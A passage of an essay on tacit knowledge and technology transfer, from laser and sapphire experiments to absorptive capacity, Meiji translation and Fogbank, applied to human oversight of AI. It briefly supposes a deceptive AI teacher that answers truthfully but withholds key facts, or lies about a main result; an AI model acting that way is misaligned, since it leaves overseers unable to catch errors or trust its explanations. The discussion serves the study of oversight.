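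Two examples show what the documents left out. In one design, the metal electrodes had to follow a curve. The source laboratory supplied it as a set of equations and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Collins estimates that a builder who didn't know rough shaping was enough would lose perhaps six months and £2,000. In the other case, a Canadian expert could see that a laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, but only because of his previous experience. People then thought the inductance was insignificant, and nobody could have put its importance in a manual before noticing it. The inventors of a later version were still discovering how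 to control it, and one had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

The university groups feared competition and deliberately withheld some of what they knew. They often answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which looked open but left visitors unable to ask about things they didn't know mattered. Scientists also held back details from their articles. Collins later concluded that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but wasn't. The study is therefore better evidence that people did not write the knowledge down than that they could not have.

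### Repeating a measurement from Moscow

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a harder case. An object's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO want mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

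The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Energy can leak away through the thread, the clamp that holds it, or the remaining air, and every leak makes the Q look lower than it is. Braginsky and two colleagues discussed the method in a book, available in English from 1985. They wrote that it was important to have a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, and suggested pork fat. A diagram showed the crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the thread was drawn short just to simplify the drawing.

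In the summer of 1998 a Glasgow team visited Moscow for a week, and then a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, visited Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said, so the failure was partly due to missing information.

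Checkhov came back in 1999 with another crystal. After spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West, and got a similar result with American-grown sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so someone new had learned the skill and could take it to other laboratories.

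Glasgow had learned mostly small, practical things. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. For most runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved a pumping time of about two and a half hours and left more time for trials. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied this and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

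These details are easy to write down now that the visits have shown which ones mattered, except for the amount of grease. Too much made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip, so experimenters judged the amount by the look of the faint band it left on the crystal. Collins also records that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Moscow result independently, using tungsten wire. This weakens the case for personal contact, because a capable group could also reinvent the skill.

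### What a handful of cases can establish

The people who failed in these cases were professional physicists who already knew the theory, so a reader who has the right concepts cannot always reproduce a result from published accounts. An overseer who also lacks the concepts is in a worse position than any of these physicists.

These cases can't show how often written instructions fail to pass on a skill. Collins warned that his laser builders were probably "untypically suitable" for his argument. Their field was so new that they had learned little of the relevant skill during their training, and much of that skill was embodied in objects a sociologist could see. Comparable studies exist of weapons laboratories, biological procedures and veterinary surgery, but adding cases doesn't help much in estimating the frequency if researchers tend to pick techniques that were hard to pass on.

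The case studies also cannot isolate the effect of personal contact. Six of the twelve links between laser groups grew out of earlier exchanges of information, so the groups with good contacts may also have been better prepared. In Glasgow, Checkhov's visits also brought new thread, a better crystal and another year of practice. A proper test would have given one group his notes and materials and sent him in person to another. Pinch (2013) questions whether some of Collins's examples support the conclusions he draws from them.

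Klein (2016), in *Measuring Tacit Knowledge*, observes that empirical studies of tacit knowledge are rare and points to David Chan's work on pairs of trainee physicians. The trainees in each pair have similar explicit knowledge but different amounts of experience, so the design comes closer to separating what people can learn by reading from what they learn on the job.

### Would an AI teacher leave the same things out?

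Collins used the sapphire case to list reasons why knowledge fails to transfer. The simplest is concealment, which includes leaving out details because a journal has no room for them. An AI system has no page limit, and an honest one has no secrets to protect, but a deceptive one could use the laser builders' tactic of answering every question correctly and volunteering nothing.

Honest teachers also leave things out because they and the learner think different details matter. Checkhov would hardly have thought to mention the length of his thread to people who did not know to ask. An AI teacher faces the same problem, and greater knowledge can make it worse. Truong and colleagues model a teacher who tries one concept after another until one of them connects with something the learner already knows. In the simplest version, the average number of attempts is

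number of concepts the teacher has ÷ (number shared with the learner + 1)

A teacher with 1,000 concepts, 9 of them shared with the learner, needs 100 attempts on average to find a shared one. The average falls to 10 if 99 concepts are shared, and rises to 1,000 if the teacher has 10,000 concepts and only 9 are shared. A real tutor would do better by asking the learner questions and using the answers to choose where to start. A faster machine helps less, because the learner has to sit through every attempt.

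Some knowledge, such as how much grease to use, can be taught only by showing. An AI system that can produce pictures, simulations and practice exercises can show people a good deal. Showing is difficult when there is nothing for a person to see, as with a pattern spread across thousands of measurements. The system can chart the pattern, but in doing so it chooses which aspects the person sees.

Experts may also fail to recognise what they are doing. A visitor can copy an expert's habit without either of them noticing it, partly because they have similar hands and work at similar speeds. A person cannot pick up habits this way from a program that compares millions of designs. However, researchers can copy a program, change one part and run it again to see what the result depends on, which they cannot do with Checkhov.

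Collins also lists abilities such as speaking a native language, which people use without knowing how they do it. In 2001 he wrote that people pass these on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models have since learned to produce fluent sentences from vast amounts of text, without anyone writing out all the rules. So a learner can acquire an ability that nobody has explained if it can absorb enough examples. This is of little help to a human overseer, who could never read that much.

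### What working side by side adds

The Glasgow team's account of Checkhov's visits shows that apprenticeship works partly through correction. He would suggest a small change to the apparatus and the team would see the reading improve, or he would warn that one of their changes would make things worse, and it did. A manual can list common mistakes, but its author has to guess them in advance, and few authors would think to list Glasgow's main one. After several runs gave the same value, the team would accept it as the crystal's true Q, whereas Checkhov would keep varying the set-up for days before he believed it.

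Working together also lets people look at the same thing at the same time. The phrase "enough grease" means little on paper, but it becomes usable when two people examine the same band on the same crystal and one says it looks slightly thin.

An experienced worker can also choose what to try next. Tungsten wire could give a reading about twice as high as silk, but it needed careful polishing and was much more sensitive to poor clamping. The Moscow experimenters first found the approximate value with silk in a moderate vacuum, and saved tungsten and the best vacuum for the final measurement. A beginner who started with those would have spent far longer on each failure and learned less from it.

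The learner also needs to know that success is possible. A physicist told Collins that nobody who built a helium–neon laser would believe it could work unless they already knew it could, because lining it up takes so much patience. Someone who thought cycling took one minute to learn would give up after a few falls and conclude that bicycles were a hoax. As an easy written substitute, Collins proposes that experimenters report how hard the work was, for instance that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven. Overseers could ask an AI system for the same kind of record, including its failed attempts.

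Within days of arriving in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were right, although they had not seen a single high reading. They stayed confident through months of failure and after Checkhov's mistake about the crystal. They had some grounds for this. The claimed value broke no known law, accidental errors in this experiment nearly always make Q look too low, and Checkhov's predictions about small adjustments kept coming true. But Collins notes that cheating would have been very easy, for example by putting a false time scale on the chart. Being right about every small adjustment shows skill, but a skilled person could still lie about the main result, and so could an AI tutor whose lessons always work.

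### The economists' reply

Economists have a more ordinary explanation for much of this, which is that nobody wrote the knowledge down because doing so did not pay. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take a sceptical view of tacit knowledge and base their argument on what they call a codebook, an agreed dictionary that lets people decode what others have recorded. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrate on knowledge that people could articulate but apparently haven't.

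They point out that knowledge described as tacit includes two situations that look alike from outside. In one, nobody has ever recorded the knowledge. In the other, a codebook exists, but the group's members know it so well that they never open it. A sociologist who watches physicists work without a manual may conclude that their knowledge is tacit when it is in textbooks they read as students.

To create a codebook, people first need to agree on concepts and terms, which takes a lot of work in a young field where both keep changing. Once they share a vocabulary, each addition takes less work. The history of the TEA laser partly fits this account. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, but a later one gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so, one American group's first response to that article was to telephone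 its authors and ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Codification was clearly worthwhile when the Canadian laboratories licensed their designs to companies, but the laboratories still provided continuing consultancy along with the engineers' drawings.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that the economists fail to distinguish knowledge about the world from skill. A complete description of how a crystal is suspended is knowledge about the world, while being able to hang one well is a skill. They add that most useful knowledge mixes the tacit and the codified, and that codifying knowledge changes the character of some of it and is not always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early knowledge-management projects recorded how the company thought the work should be done but ignored what staff did in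 practice, which later proved vital.

Kimble also takes from Paul Duguid the objection that someone has to interpret the codebook itself. If that always required another codebook, the series would never end, so at some point a reader must be able to understand a codebook without the help of another. Overseers face the same prerequisite problem, because the glossary attached to an explanation also has prerequisites.

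Paying the builders of the TEA laser would not have led them to write down the importance of the transformer's inductance while they still thought it insignificant. This suggests a limit to the argument from cost. An economist could reasonably count finding out what matters as another cost, but it is a cost of research rather than of writing a manual.

The economists are right to be suspicious of claims that a skill cannot be put into words. Lynch (2013) notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that people have used the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge as a weapon in labour disputes and to protect professional autonomy. A developer that would rather not document an AI system has a similar motive for calling its workings inexplicable.

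AI also changes the economists' cost calculation. If a system can draft a thousand-page manual for almost nothing, cost is rarely a good reason to leave knowledge unwritten, and overseers can reasonably demand far more documentation than any laboratory ever produced. The effort of reading does not fall in the same way. Cowan and colleagues accept that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and completely incomprehensible to a third, so a longer manual can still be incomprehensible to the overseer.

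## Statistical studies of technology transfer

Economists have tried to measure how much a reader's background changes what they learn, which case studies such as Collins's account of the laser builders cannot show. They use data on many firms, industries and countries, and much of their work builds on the theory in Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990).

### Prior knowledge, gatekeepers and lockout

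Their argument starts with individual memory. People store new ideas by linking them to concepts they already hold, so someone who knows a subject well learns new things about it faster. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure to the background is not enough. The psychologist Harry Harlow concluded that if practice on one kind of problem stops before the learner has reliably mastered it, little carries over to the next kind.

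An organisation can learn things that most of its members could not have learned directly. When outsiders' expertise is very different from the staff's, a few people tend to become gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. How much the group can learn also depends on the colleagues, who need enough background to follow the translation. More specialised knowledge requires more background. In a field that changes quickly, a single gatekeeper may fail to see who in the organisation could use a new finding.

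The same problem would affect a panel of ten overseers that included only one specialist. If the other nine could not follow the specialist's account of an AI system's reasons, they could only defer to it, and ten votes for approval would reflect only the specialist's opinion.

Hiring experts has limited benefit because new staff do not know the company's own procedures and needs, and they take a long time to settle in. Making everyone alike does not help either, because people who share a specialised language talk to each other easily but may stop hearing from anyone else. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together.

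A company that neglects a fast-moving field early on may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It does not recognise that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it notices later, catching up costs more because it has less knowledge to build on. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, several manufacturers left the industry. Even sensible, open-minded managers can make this mistake, because they would need some of the missing knowledge to see its value. A regulator that let its technical staff fall behind AI research could end up in the same position.

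### A model of learning from others

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the idea into a formula for the knowledge a firm gains:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_rivals + T)

- z is the new technical knowledge the firm gains.
- M is the firm's own spending on research and development.
- ΣM_rivals is the total research spending of the other firms in the industry.
- θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out where others could use it, from 0 to 1.
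- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can actually take in, also from 0 to 1.

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research produces knowledge directly and also raises γ, the fraction of outside knowledge the firm can absorb and use. A difficult field lowers γ. Knowledge is harder to absorb if it is complex, changes quickly, builds on a long chain of earlier findings, or exists only in people's heads. It is also harder if its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind, so a university's basic research takes more work to use than advice from an equipment supplier. Cohen and Levinthal assume that an extra unit of the firm's own research raises γ more in harder fields.

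For a worked example, suppose rivals do 100 units of research and half of it leaks out, and universities supply another 50 units. That makes 100 units of outside knowledge available to everyone. The example also needs a specific rule for γ. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, uses a simple curve for a similar purpose, which in its plainest version can be written

γ = M ÷ (M + d)

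where d measures difficulty. It is the amount of its own research a firm must do before it can take in half of what is available. The numbers below are invented.

| Field | Firm doing 10 units of research | Firm doing 20 units of research |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 1) | Absorbs 91, gains 101 in all | Absorbs 95, gains 115 in all |
| Hard (d = 20) | Absorbs 33, gains 43 in all | Absorbs 50, gains 70 in all |

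The smaller firm absorbs 91 units of the same outside knowledge in the easy field and 33 in the hard one. Doubling its research adds about 4 units in the easy field and about 17 in the hard one. A firm that does no research absorbs nothing in either field, however much its rivals publish.

### The test on American firms

Nobody can observe γ directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested a consequence of the model. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb.

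Cohen and Levinthal's data covered 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms and included each unit's research spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, research managers had rated on a seven-point scale how relevant eleven sciences were to progress in their line of business, and how important various outside sources of knowledge were. Cohen and Levinthal treated basic sciences such as physics as harder to learn from than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because basic research is less closely aimed at a firm's needs.

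The results fitted Cohen and Levinthal's prediction. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. The results for outside sources of knowledge mostly fitted too. Universities had the strongest association with research spending, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though not all the differences between adjacent sources in this ranking were statistically significant. Computer science was an exception, because it is an applied science but showed the pattern expected of a basic one. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that it was advancing so fast that firms needed more research to keep up, which is plausible, but they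 proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

Firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where more of it leaked to rivals, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research. In the model, this happens because a firm has more to gain from learning when there is more to learn.

The test shows that firms spend as if they had to do their own research to learn, but it did not measure what any firm learned. Spending is also an ambiguous sign of learning. Grünfeld shows that in a market with two competitors, a stronger link between research and learning can lead both to do less research. Each firm knows that its own research makes it better at learning, but also that its rival will have less reason to invest and so will produce less worth learning.

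### Research spending as a measure of ability to learn

Later studies have often measured absorptive capacity by research spending. Audretsch et al. do this in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, a study of 15,259 innovative British firms between 2002 and 2014. They conclude that the ability to assimilate knowledge is critical for benefiting from nearby firms' knowledge.

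Using research spending to measure absorptive capacity can make the argument circular. In the model, research raises z directly as well as through γ. If firms that spend more on research also innovate more, the direct effect alone could be the reason. A researcher who treats the spending as absorptive capacity would then conclude that absorptive capacity matters, even if no firm learned anything from outside. Measuring the capacity by its results has the same problem, because a firm that used outside knowledge well would have a high capacity by definition.

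Spending can also be a poor measure of what a firm can absorb. Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd note that internal research may restrict what a firm takes in, for example when the research has little relevance to its existing business. Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, argues that firms also build absorptive capacity through their connections to outsiders, and that many chip makers benefited from other people's discoveries while doing little basic research. Surveys of managers may overstate the link between absorptive capacity and innovation. Zou, Ertug and George pooled earlier studies in 2018 and found a stronger link in those that used surveys than in those that used records such as spending. Surveys may measure absorptive capacity better, but managers of successful firms may also rate themselves more highly.

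A better test would measure what people know before the outside knowledge arrives, and separately measure what they do with it. A study by Katharine Wakelin came fairly close. According to *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007), she used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure the research going on around them. The innovators' exports responded more to others' research. The measures did not guarantee this result, though it still does not show what the innovators knew that the other firms did not.

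Anyone who assesses overseers could make the same mistake. Giving an agency's staff new cases to solve would show whether they can follow an AI system's explanation, but the agency's training budget and the number of systems the staff have approved do not.

### Evidence for contact with people

Several studies suggest that help from people who already have the knowledge is expensive and hard to replace. David Teece (1977) examined multinational companies' projects to transfer technology abroad and found that the transfer itself, including engineering consultation and training, took a substantial share of the budget. This contradicted the view that technology is a set of blueprints that anyone can copy at little cost. Gabriel Szulanski (1996) studied the transfer of good practices between units of the same company, where the source has less reason for secrecy. He found that the main obstacles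 were the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units. Lack of motivation, which managers usually blame, mattered less.

Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby (2001) surveyed American universities about the inventions they license to companies, and found that most needed further work from the inventor to succeed commercially. But most of the inventions were at an early stage when companies licensed them, so the companies may have needed the inventors to finish the inventions rather than to explain them.

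Fabian Waldinger studied German mathematics departments under the Nazis to separate the effect of teachers from the effect of selecting good students. After 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, and some departments lost many of their best people while others lost none. Doctoral students in departments that lost eminent professors had less successful careers than students elsewhere. They could still read the published mathematics in the library, but it did not make up for the missing teachers. However, professors also suggest good problems and recommend students for jobs, and career data cannot separate these effects from the effect of teaching mathematics.

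Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, come closer to comparing the effects of supplying equipment with those of teaching people to use it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build large industrial plants known as the 156 Projects. It supplied modern machinery and sent experts to train Chinese engineers, production supervisors and skilled technicians. Some plants did not receive all the help that was planned, because their projects ran late for reasons particular to them and the alliance between the two countries then ended unexpectedly. Giorcelli and Li use these accidents to compare steel plants that received different kinds of help, following them for more than four decades. This design is better than comparing companies that chose to pay for training with companies that did not, since companies that choose training may be better run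 in other ways.

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that plants receiving both machinery and training performed much better for a long time, while the benefit of machinery alone was short-lived. A machine without training is like an answer without understanding. In another version, Giorcelli and Li compare the Soviet-aided projects with projects that China completed alone using domestic technology. They report that the Soviet technology itself had large and lasting effects, and that the experts' know-how added to them. All the versions indicate that training helped, but they leave some doubt about how quickly the benefit of machines fades without it.

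### Evidence for books in the reader's language

The most ambitious study of written knowledge, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein's *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), supports the opposite conclusion. It examines why Japan industrialised in the late nineteenth century when other countries outside the West did not. In 1883, fifteen years after the political reforms of the Meiji Restoration and twenty-five years after the country opened to trade, about four-fifths of Japan's exports were still primary products. By 1896, the share of manufactured goods in exports had tripled.

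Their explanation is that Japanese people had become able to read how to make things. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 per cent of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese began with a similarly low number, but had 706 technical books in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890, by which time only English and French had more.

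Translators first had to create the vocabulary. In 1854 an American expedition brought a working locomotive and telegraph to Japan, but seeing the machines did not give people a way to discuss them, and they coined hardly any more new words over the next decade than before. The government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from around 100 a year to more than 1,000. Translators built the new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". A reader might not guess its meaning, but would easily remember it after learning what a telegraph was.

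To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry had to gain from British technology by comparing the words in the industry's English technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared a lot of vocabulary with the patents, while manuals on lead or charcoal shared very little. The measure does not depend on what anyone chose to translate, so it cannot be high just because Japanese officials picked industries they expected to succeed.

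Japanese exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, but only after the burst of translation. Until about 1890, Japan's exports, like those of other poor regions, tended to shift away from the industries that relied most on British technology.

The international comparison supports the explanation less strongly than Japan's own history does. Outside Japan, the link between patents and export growth was only slightly above zero in regions that spoke one of the four languages best supplied with books. This was about 8 percentage points higher than in other regions, where the link was about minus 7 points. Access to books may have kept the well-supplied regions from falling behind in the new industries, but it did not produce anything like Japan's surge.

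### Books and teachers together

Besides using books, Japan's government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who gave 9,506 person-years of service, and sent students and officials abroad. One official wrote that the country should ship home "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, along with each dead one. Elementary school enrolment reached about 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls by 1890. Cotton mills that employed a college-educated engineer in the 1890s were more productive than those that did not. The engineers had learned from both foreign teachers and technical manuals.

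Juhász and colleagues note that the hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before exports took off, while the growth in books came at about the right time to explain the surge. This is evidence against foreign instructors having caused the surge directly. It is weaker evidence against a delayed effect, because a student who entered the new engineering college in the early 1870s would have reached a senior position only in the 1880s.

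The study also could not have found that instructors mattered more than books, because it measured only knowledge written down in patents and manuals. The researchers deliberately left out tacit knowledge to study what happens when codified knowledge becomes available. They describe access to codified knowledge as perhaps necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation, and treat investment in tacit knowledge as a complement.

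The Chinese and Japanese results conflict less than they first appear to. The Chinese comparison concerns what training adds to machinery, while the Japanese one concerns what readable books add in a country that was also importing teachers. Neither compares having only books with having only teachers, so I would not credit either one alone. Both cases are consistent with teachers helping a first group of people understand, and books then spreading that group's knowledge to thousands of others.

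An AI developer could imitate both parts, but the dictionary would be harder to produce. Japanese translators could draw on people who understood steam engines in English and could explain them in Japanese. At the start, nobody could do the same for knowledge that only a machine has. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for a machine's concepts. This would give overseers labels, but they would still have to learn the concepts, just as Japanese readers had to learn what a telegraph did before the word for it, *denshin*, was useful to them.

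### AI as a second learner inside the firm

The theory of absorptive capacity assumes that people do all the learning. In *Minds and machines* (2026), Pedota drew on a review of earlier research and interviews with experts at eight firms built around AI to argue that this no longer holds. A company can now take in outside knowledge both through its staff, who learn by linking new ideas to old ones, and through its AI systems, which find statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

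The second route requires suitable data and staff who know how to prepare it, adjust the system and fit the system into the way the company works. Past investment therefore still determines what a firm can learn next, as Cohen and Levinthal expected, although accumulated data can now partly replace accumulated expertise.

This changes what the γ of a whole firm means. Suppose a drug company's staff can absorb 20 per cent of the relevant research published each year, and its AI system can use another 50 per cent. If the company acts on everything the system finds, it behaves like a firm with a γ of 0.7, but its managers still understand only what people have absorbed. Sales and patents could rise while the managers' ability to question the system stayed the same or declined, and a study that measured absorptive capacity by results would record only the improvement. This is a concern because,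 as Pedota mentions, knowledge built into a system can go out of date as conditions change, and someone has to notice when it does.

Pedota also argues that firms will need new ways of passing knowledge from AI to people, because the usual ones depend on people working and talking together. A gatekeeper can learn the material before translating it for colleagues, but an employee who doesn't understand an AI system's conclusion can only repeat it.

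### A teacher far ahead of its pupils

Economists disagree about whether being far behind helps a country. A country with old technology has more to copy, so each successful step can be larger, but it may also need more skilled workers for each step. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, express the gain from imitation as a rate of catching up multiplied by the gap to the leader. Whether a larger gap increases the gain therefore depends on how fast the rate falls as the gap grows. A country 50 units behind that closes 4 per cent of the gap in a year gains 2 units. With a gap of 1,000 units, it would gain 40 units at the same rate, but only 1 if the rate fell to 0.1 per cent.

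According to Leahy and Neary, a study by Magnus Blomström and Ari Kokko found that local companies learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest. Most of the technology that Japanese industries were absorbing after 1880 came from the First Industrial Revolution and was decades old. Juhász and colleagues argue that Japanese industry could not take in newer methods until it had mastered these older ones. This is similar to teaching concepts in the right order, but an overseer cannot always start with the easier material, because the plan that needs approval may depend on the AI system's newest ideas.

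All these studies concern gaps between groups of people. Soviet engineers had once been beginners, and the machines they brought were designed for human operators. The importers also had a check that overseers may lack. If a mill's owners misunderstood the manual, the thread broke and they could try again. A study of exports or steel output can therefore show whether people learned to make something work under conditions they could test, but not whether they could have caught a teacher who was misleading them about a result that would take years to appear.

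One of the model's assumptions limits how far the comparison can be taken. Cohen and Levinthal assume that the harder a field is, the more a firm's own research improves its ability to learn. Leahy and Neary object that this cannot hold at every level of difficulty, because where absorption is impossible, no amount of the learner's own research will help. The earlier example fits their objection. In the hard field, with a difficulty of 20, doubling a firm's research from 10 units to 20 let it absorb about 17 more units of outside knowledge. With a difficulty of 1,000, the same doubling adds only about 1 unit, from about 1 to 2.

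Lowering the difficulty would help such a learner much more than extra study. If a teacher lowered the difficulty from 1,000 to 20, a firm doing 10 units of research would absorb 33 units instead of 1. In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, knowledge is easier to absorb when it is aimed at the learner's needs, and an AI tutor could aim its lessons more precisely than any university or supplier. Data on firms and countries cannot settle whether it could do so for an idea that no human yet has, because in every transfer they record, some people already understood what the others were trying to learn.

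## Records of knowledge that was lost

Every transfer in those studies had someone at the source who understood the technology. Such people retire, and a group that stops using a skill can end up with nobody able to teach it, even if it still has the manuals. AI oversight runs this risk too, because an AI system may take over work that people learned to judge by doing it.

### Weapons designers who can no longer test

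In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the ability to design nuclear weapons could disappear. Their paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, uses the historical record and interviews with designers to argue that textbooks leave out much of what a designer needs. This challenges the usual assumption that the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks.

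They summarised the argument in the newspaper The Independent, starting with the wartime Manhattan Project. Its physicists expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. The Los Alamos laboratory was set up to design the bomb, and Edward Teller remembered Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, telling him to stay away because the work there was too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be easier.

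Nuclear weapons designers learned judgement largely by predicting how a test would go and then seeing how wrong they were. Their computer programs were approximations, so they had to know when to trust them. Without tests, designers can still run the programs but no longer find out whether that trust is justified. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the weapons. A test ban could start this loss of knowledge while the weapons still existed.

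"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" also points out that later national programmes generally took longer than the first, although everyone involved knew by then that a bomb was possible. This is weak evidence about design skill, because the length of a programme also depends on its budget and on how long it takes to make the material. The paper's interviews with weapons designers may be biased, since designers facing a test ban had good reason to say that their judgement was irreplaceable. Still, their account of acquiring that judgement by seeing how their designs performed in tests is plausible. If it is right, overseers who approve plans without ever learning how they turned out will not develop such judgement either.

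### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The plant that made it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of it to refurbish an ageing warhead, the W76. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left.

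NNSA knew this was a risk and allowed two years to test and perfect the process. It planned to open a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and develop a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 for lack of money and resumed only in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it still could. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

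In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort did not fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, but only $22 million went to solving the production problems. The rest paid for reviving the substitute and keeping an assembly plant on standby.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal that explains why the new Fogbank didn't work as intended. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new material was purer than the original. Fogbank needed one of the original impurities to work, so the engineers had to change the process to restore it.

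If the original makers had never noticed that the impurity mattered, even a complete archive of what they knew would not have included that fact. The builders of early TEA lasers, for example, had not noticed that the inductance of their transformers mattered. A veteran of the old plant might have noticed that the new batches were somehow different but been just as puzzled about why they failed.

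NNSA rejected GAO's account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank, but accepted that retirements had made it harder to build a new production line from scratch. In a separate comment on press coverage, the Center read the GAO report as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise. GAO observed that the plant's delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's delay.

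The $69 million is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by forgetting. The two years NNSA set aside for relearning are a better measure, because NNSA would have needed that time even under perfect management. The loss was also reversible, and by 2009 NNSA described the new material as at least as good as the original. Its engineers knew what a working batch had to do and could keep trying until they made one, but an overseer who must approve a single irreversible action cannot try again.

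### How fast a factory forgets

*Learning and Forgetting* (2000), by the economist Lanier Benkard, estimates a rate of loss, which neither weapons case provides. It uses Lockheed's production records for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Workers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more of them, but Lockheed's hours per aircraft rose after the company cut production in the mid-1970s. The standard learning curve, which counts every aircraft ever built, predicts no such rise.

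Benkard therefore let experience decay:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft built last month

His estimate of 0.96 means a loss of 4 per cent a month, which leaves about 61 per cent of experience after a year without production. In the equation, experience depends more on the recent pace of work than on the total ever done. A factory that builds two aircraft a month for many years levels off at an experience of 50 aircraft, because it then loses as much experience each month as it gains. If it slows to one a month, its experience falls towards 25, even though its total output keeps growing.

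Part of this decay came from staff turnover, since Lockheed laid people off and moved others between jobs. The estimate therefore covers what the factory lost, which may be more than its individual workers forgot. Rates also vary a lot between studies. Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that American wartime shipyards would have kept only about 3 per cent of their experience after a year, but a later reanalysis by Peter Thompson found much slower forgetting. All of these studies measure speed or productivity, and a mechanic who has become slow may still understand the aircraft, so the figure of 39 per cent a year doesn't measure how fast people lose understanding.

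### Henrich's model of Tasmania

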